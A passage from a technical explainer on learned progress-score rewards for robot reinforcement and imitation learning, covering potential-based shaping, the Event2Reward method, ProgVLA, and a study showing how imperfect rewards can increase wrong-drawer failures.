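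This "push-back" lowers scores for good attempts as well as bad ones. Suppose the robot reaches a state that has the expert label 0.80. If the expert target (0.80) and the push-back target (0.9 times the current score p) have equal weight, the score settles where p = (0.80 + 0.9p)/2, or about 0.73. On a simple reaching task, the robot's return peaked early and then declined. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back penalized behavior that had become nearly as good as the expert's.

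The simulated test used six tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with five training runs per task, and the estimator learned from 100 successful episodes of each. On most tasks, the robot learned faster with this reward than with any of three other learned rewards. Push-back helped most with opening a door and hammering. Without it, the time-trained score still beat the other rewards on opening a drawer and reaching. Meta-World episodes usually run for a fixed number of steps, which removes the robot's incentive to stop just short of the goal.

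Evidence from real robots suggests that adding up scores can favor the wrong runs. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, summed the rewards from three models over recorded robot runs and compared the totals with human ratings. The models were ReWiND, the only one they fitted to t/T; Generative Value Learning, which prompted GPT-5; and Robo-Dopamine. The better-rated run of a pair got the higher total 72–77% of the time in simple pick-and-place tasks, but only 52–62% of the time in tasks with tools, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

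In one run, the robot poured nuts beside the plate while the rewards from ReWiND and Generative Value Learning kept rising. A sum of rewards also grows with the length of a run, so differences in duration could explain some of the disagreement. Tian and colleagues didn't train a policy on these rewards. The weak results weren't specific to the time-trained model. Adding videos of real failures to the prompt for Generative Value Learning improved its accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, while written descriptions of failures hardly helped.

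### Paying for changes in the score

If the reward is instead the change in score, p_{t+1} − p_t, waiting at 0.9 earns nothing, and the rewards over an episode add up to the final score minus the first. If a robot raises its score from 0.2 to 0.9, drops the object so that the score falls to 0.3, and then brings the score back to 0.9, it earns 0.7 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.7. It would earn the same without the drop, so it can't gain extra reward by repeatedly dropping and regrasping the object. The gains and losses are only guaranteed to cancel if each moment has a single score. VLAC predicts the change between two frames directly, so its predictions for a loss and a recovery may not cancel.

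A clock-like estimator rewards elapsed time. In the block-stacking example, its score rises by 0.05 per second for 20 seconds, so a robot that stands still for 20 seconds scores 1.0, while one that finishes the tower in 10 seconds scores 0.5.

### When shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add such rewards to a task's own reward without changing which policy is best. Their method is called potential-based shaping, and Nie and colleagues use it in Event2Reward. The robot's reward at step t is

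r_t + β(γp_{t+1} − p_t),

where r_t is the ordinary task reward, γ is the discount factor, β sets the strength of the shaping, and the progress score p serves as the "potential". To get the total effect over an episode of T steps, multiply each step's shaping reward by γᵗ and add them up. The scores in the middle cancel, which leaves

β(γᵀp_T − p_0).

The starting score, p_0, doesn't depend on what the robot does next. If engineers also set p_T to zero whenever an episode ends, the shaping rewards add up to −βp_0 for every policy. Shaping then shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best, even if p only tracks elapsed time.

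Setting the final score to zero makes the last step cancel the shaping rewards the robot received earlier. With γ = 1, β = 1 and a starting score of 0, a run that ends with the plug on the rim of the socket gains 0.96 in shaping rewards and then loses 0.96. A successful run gains and loses 0.98, but also receives the task reward of 1.

Keeping the final score can change the best policy. Suppose the plug is on the rim, and the robot can either stop there or push. Pushing succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise knocks the plug to the floor, where the score is 0.10. If the final score counts, pushing is worth 0.3 × (1 + 0.98) + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.66 and stopping is worth 0.96, so the best policy is to leave the plug on the rim. If the final score is set to zero, pushing is worth 0.30 and stopping is worth 0, so pushing correctly ranks higher.

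The task reward also has to be correct. If it comes from a success detector that counts a plug on the rim as inserted, shaping does not correct the mistake. Without any task reward, the shaping terms either give every policy the same total or, if the final score counts, reward the robot for ending with a high score rather than for finishing the task. Intermediate scores cancel only if each moment gets the same score at the end of one step and at the start of the next. This is one reason to freeze the estimator while the policy learns, as Nie and colleagues do.

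The result concerns the best policy, not how quickly the robot finds it. A score that rises when the plug falls immediately rewards the robot for a mistake, and the robot may need many episodes to learn from the later loss of that reward. With limited training, a wrong score can therefore leave the robot performing worse than it would with no score.

### Event2Reward: time labels for the scale, events for the direction

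Event2Reward, published in October 2026, is designed to make the score change in the right direction during training without anyone having to specify how much progress a mistake loses. Time labels from clean successes set the scale from 0 to 1. Frames from marked events get no time labels and are trained only through a comparison with a reference frame from the same run.

| Event | What the loss requires of the score |
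|---|---|
| Stall | Stay within 0.02 of the score before the stall |
| Loss followed by recovery | Stay below the scores before the loss and after the recovery, normally by 0.1 |
| Loss without recovery | Stay at least 0.1 below the score before the loss |
| No further progress before the recording ends | Never exceed the score at the last advance |

The loss is the square of any violation. If the score was 0.60 before an unrecovered drop of the cup and 0.65 afterward, the violation is 0.65 − 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.15, and the loss is 0.0225. The loss is zero if the later score is 0.50 or lower. The 0.1 margin is a training setting, not an estimate of how much work the drop undid.

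The final dataset contains 72,592 real-robot runs, of which 46,958 failed. Nie and colleagues tested the method's components separately in a smaller experiment on four long simulated tasks from LIBERO. All the estimators started from the same model, which had been trained on time labels from successful runs, and were then trained further with different kinds of supervision. A frozen pretrained policy supplied the robot's actions, and reinforcement learning trained small corrections to them using the task reward plus a shaping reward. The main measure is the area under the learning curve, which amounts to the average success rate during training.

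| Source of the shaping reward | Learning-curve area | Success at the last evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| None (task reward only) | 14.9% | 27.1% |
| Time labels | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Time labels and whole-run preferences | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Event comparisons alone | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| Time labels and event comparisons | 36.7% | 74.7% |

Adding event comparisons nearly doubled the area, from 19.6% to 36.7%. With five training runs per task, the 95% confidence interval for this gain is about 4 to 30 percentage points. The interval doesn't account for variation between estimators, because there was only one of each kind. The extra data alone doesn't explain the gain, because the area was 19.1% when the researchers kept the same mix of training data but switched off the comparison loss.

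Time labels alone also did better on average than the task reward, as they did in the PRIME simulations, but the difference here is within the noise.

Preferences between whole runs added nothing here, even though the model picked the successful run from a pair 98% of the time on the four tasks. Shaping uses changes in score from one moment to the next, and a preference between two runs doesn't indicate when the worse one went wrong.

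### Why the comparisons fail without a scale

Training the robot on scores from event comparisons alone gave the worst results, although that estimator got the direction of change right most often. Nie and colleagues took 46 runs in which the robot permanently lost progress and compared the score before each loss with 16 later scores. The later score was lower 58.9% of the time with event comparisons alone, 54.5% with both kinds of supervision and 41.6% with time labels alone. The estimator trained with both kinds of supervision gave the best reward in the experiment but still got almost half of these comparisons wrong.

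The comparisons-only estimator's scores varied by only 0.0021 on average within a run, compared with 0.51 for the combined version. Shaping with scores that vary so little adds almost nothing to a task reward of 1. The loss probably caused this lack of variation, because three of its four requirements can only push scores down and nothing in it requires a finished task to score near 1.

Multiplying the tiny scores by a large constant might have made them useful, but the experiment kept β at 1. The comparison therefore shows that the two kinds of supervision work well together in this setup, but not that event comparisons need time labels in particular, since another way of fixing the scale might also work.

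### Results in simulation and on real robots

A larger experiment compared the full Event2Reward model with two other learned rewards on 40 LIBERO tasks, again with five training runs per task. The table shows average success at the last evaluation within the training budget.

| Task group | Task reward only | Robo-Dopamine | Robometer | Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 36.8% | 36.7% | 34.0% | 46.9% |
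| Object | 47.4% | 57.6% | 60.6% | 72.2% |
| Goal | 66.4% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 76.3% |
| LIBERO-10 | 26.8% | 31.7% | 40.9% | 54.6% |

Robometer beat the task reward alone on two groups but fell below it on Spatial and Goal. The Spatial difference is small enough to be due to chance. On Goal, the deficit was 9.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17. All the learned rewards went through the same shaping formula, so Robometer probably slowed learning on Goal rather than changing the robot's objective. More training might have closed the gap.

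Event2Reward and Robometer trained on the same 200 runs from each group before policy learning began. For Spatial, these were 114 demonstrations, 58 flawed successes and 28 failures. The other groups each had 75 demonstrations, 64 flawed successes and 61 failures. Robo-Dopamine got one demonstration per task, as its procedure prescribes, so its results are harder to compare. Event2Reward also differs from Robometer in its underlying model, pretraining and use of a goal image.

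The small set of runs from the target tasks seems to have mattered more than the large annotated dataset. On the Object group, a version that skipped training on that dataset reached 70.1%, two points lower than the version that included it. With 40 target runs instead of 200, the two versions reached 67.0% and 64.5%. The confidence intervals for the corresponding gains in learning-curve area include zero.

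The real-robot experiments also included three tasks easier than the insertion tasks described in the first section: stacking bowls, pressing buttons in order and putting vegetables on a plate. Average success on these three was 66.7% with the task reward alone, 81.7% with Robometer and 90.0% with Event2Reward. Each figure comes from three runs per task, with 30 minutes of training and 20 test episodes per run. Nie and colleagues had a person judge success during training, so the task reward was only as reliable as that person's judgment.

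For each real task, Event2Reward and Robometer were adapted to five successful runs and five flawed ones. Marking the events in the five flawed runs took about a minute, which is short enough to be practical for a single task. In a further test on plug insertion, the robot reached ten successes in a row after 15 minutes with Event2Reward and after 45 minutes with the task reward alone, but each result comes from only one training run.

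### Using the scores to choose what to imitate

Wrong scores cause a different problem in imitation learning, where they change how strongly the policy copies each recorded action. An estimator that tracked elapsed time perfectly would at least weight all the actions in a demonstration equally, but one with uneven errors can give more weight to the wrong actions. If its score rises by 0.04 while the robot drops a cup and by 0.02 during a clean grasp, the policy copies the drop more strongly than the grasp.

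The policy tests in earlier sections are consistent with this. Weights from plain time labels made policies perform worse in all eight PRIME comparisons, UR-VC's small gain could be due to chance, and ReTVL's weights clearly improved performance.

*ProgVLA* provides some evidence in favor of purely temporal targets. It uses only successful demonstrations and labels step t of a T-step run with 1 − (T − t)/500. A 100-step demonstration therefore starts at 0.80 and a 300-step one at 0.40, whereas t/T would start both at 0. One output predicts this label from the observations and the recorded action, and another predicts it from the observations alone. The difference between them is the estimated advantage, and actions with a higher advantage get more weight. Another output detects the last part of a demonstration, and those steps can get twice the weight of early ones.

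With these outputs, the policy succeeded in 91.1% of attempts on LIBERO. Without them, average success was 2.3 points lower. Success fell from 96.0% to 90.6% on tasks with varied objects and from 88.6% to 85.1% on long tasks, but hardly changed on the other two groups of tasks. If the comparison used 2,000 attempts per policy, as in the main evaluation, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain is about 0.4 to 4.2 points, again leaving out variation between training runs.

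Predicting the time left may raise success by helping the policy represent the scene, rather than by helping it choose better actions. Removing the progress outputs also removes a training signal for the part of the network that interprets the camera images. The paper calls the advantage "weakly identified" because every demonstration succeeds, and suggests that it mostly reweights phases of the task. The benefit is real but small, though the label takes no effort to produce. By comparison, removing the module that condenses the policy's inputs lowered success by 16.0 points.

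Ayalew and colleagues tested a time-trained score on worse data. They collected 40 real-robot recordings for each of four tasks, half of them failures, such as a gripper missing a drawer handle by a few centimeters. They had trained their estimator only on human kitchen videos. When training the policies, they weighted each action by exp(0.1 × reward), so the weight depended on the score's level rather than its change. The resulting policies beat those trained with ordinary imitation or two other reward models on all four tasks, with 20 attempts per policy.

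Under this formula, increasing the reward by 1 raises the weight by only 11%, so a large improvement is somewhat surprising. But most of the failures here stopped far from the goal, and distinguishing them from successes is much easier than finding a slip within a successful demonstration.

### When training increases a specific kind of failure

A rising success rate doesn't prove that the reward is sound. Liang and colleagues point out that a policy's performance also depends on the learning algorithm and the robot's control system. Luo and colleagues show a more direct problem, where a particular failure increases along with success.

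The simulated robot had to open the middle of three drawers. Before reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the change in each rate, in percentage points, after training on different rewards.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Actual task completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
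| RoboReward's grade | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's recipe, with its progress score | +5.7 | +11.1 |

None of these rewards came from a model trained only on time labels. The first two learned rewards don't use a progress score. The recipe uses one that Robometer learns partly from time labels, but it also relies on the success output to end the episode. In a related set of drawer episodes, this output detected a "success" in 89% of wrong-drawer failures and 73% of real successes, and it did so earlier in the failures. Because the recipe penalizes every step, the robot gets more reward when a false detection ends the episode early. Much of the problem therefore probably comes from the success output rather than the time labels.

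The mechanism would apply to a time-trained score too. When training balances reward against staying close to the original policy, an outcome's new share is proportional to its old share times exp(r/β), where r is its reward and a larger β (a different quantity from the shaping strength) means weaker optimization. Robometer's success probability averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and about 0.18 for other failures. If each episode got the average for its type and β were 1, successes would rise from 17% to 23% of episodes, wrong-drawer failures would rise from 14% to 18%, and other failures would fall from 69% to 58%. Training can therefore make the robot open the wrong drawer more often even if that scores lower than opening the right one, as long as it scores higher than the robot's usual failures.

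An ordinary accuracy test can miss the problem because most failures are easy to recognize. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The problem also appeared on a real robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on actual completion.

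Luo and colleagues propose a check that engineers can run before training. The engineers collect episodes from the starting policy, label the outcomes, and compare the average reward for each kind of failure with the average for the episodes it could replace. If the failure's average is higher, training will probably make that failure more common. The check correctly predicted the result in all nine of their studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. Engineers could run the same check on an estimator trained on time labels, looking at failures such as near misses, dropped objects and long waits.

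They also fixed the reward in simulation without outcome labels. After each episode, they moved the other drawers back to their starting positions in the recorded frames, re-rendered the images and scored them with Robometer, so an episode that only opened the wrong drawer showed no useful movement. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. A simpler rule, which gave zero reward whenever another drawer moved by more than a millimeter, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 episodes, because nearly every successful episode had nudged another drawer.
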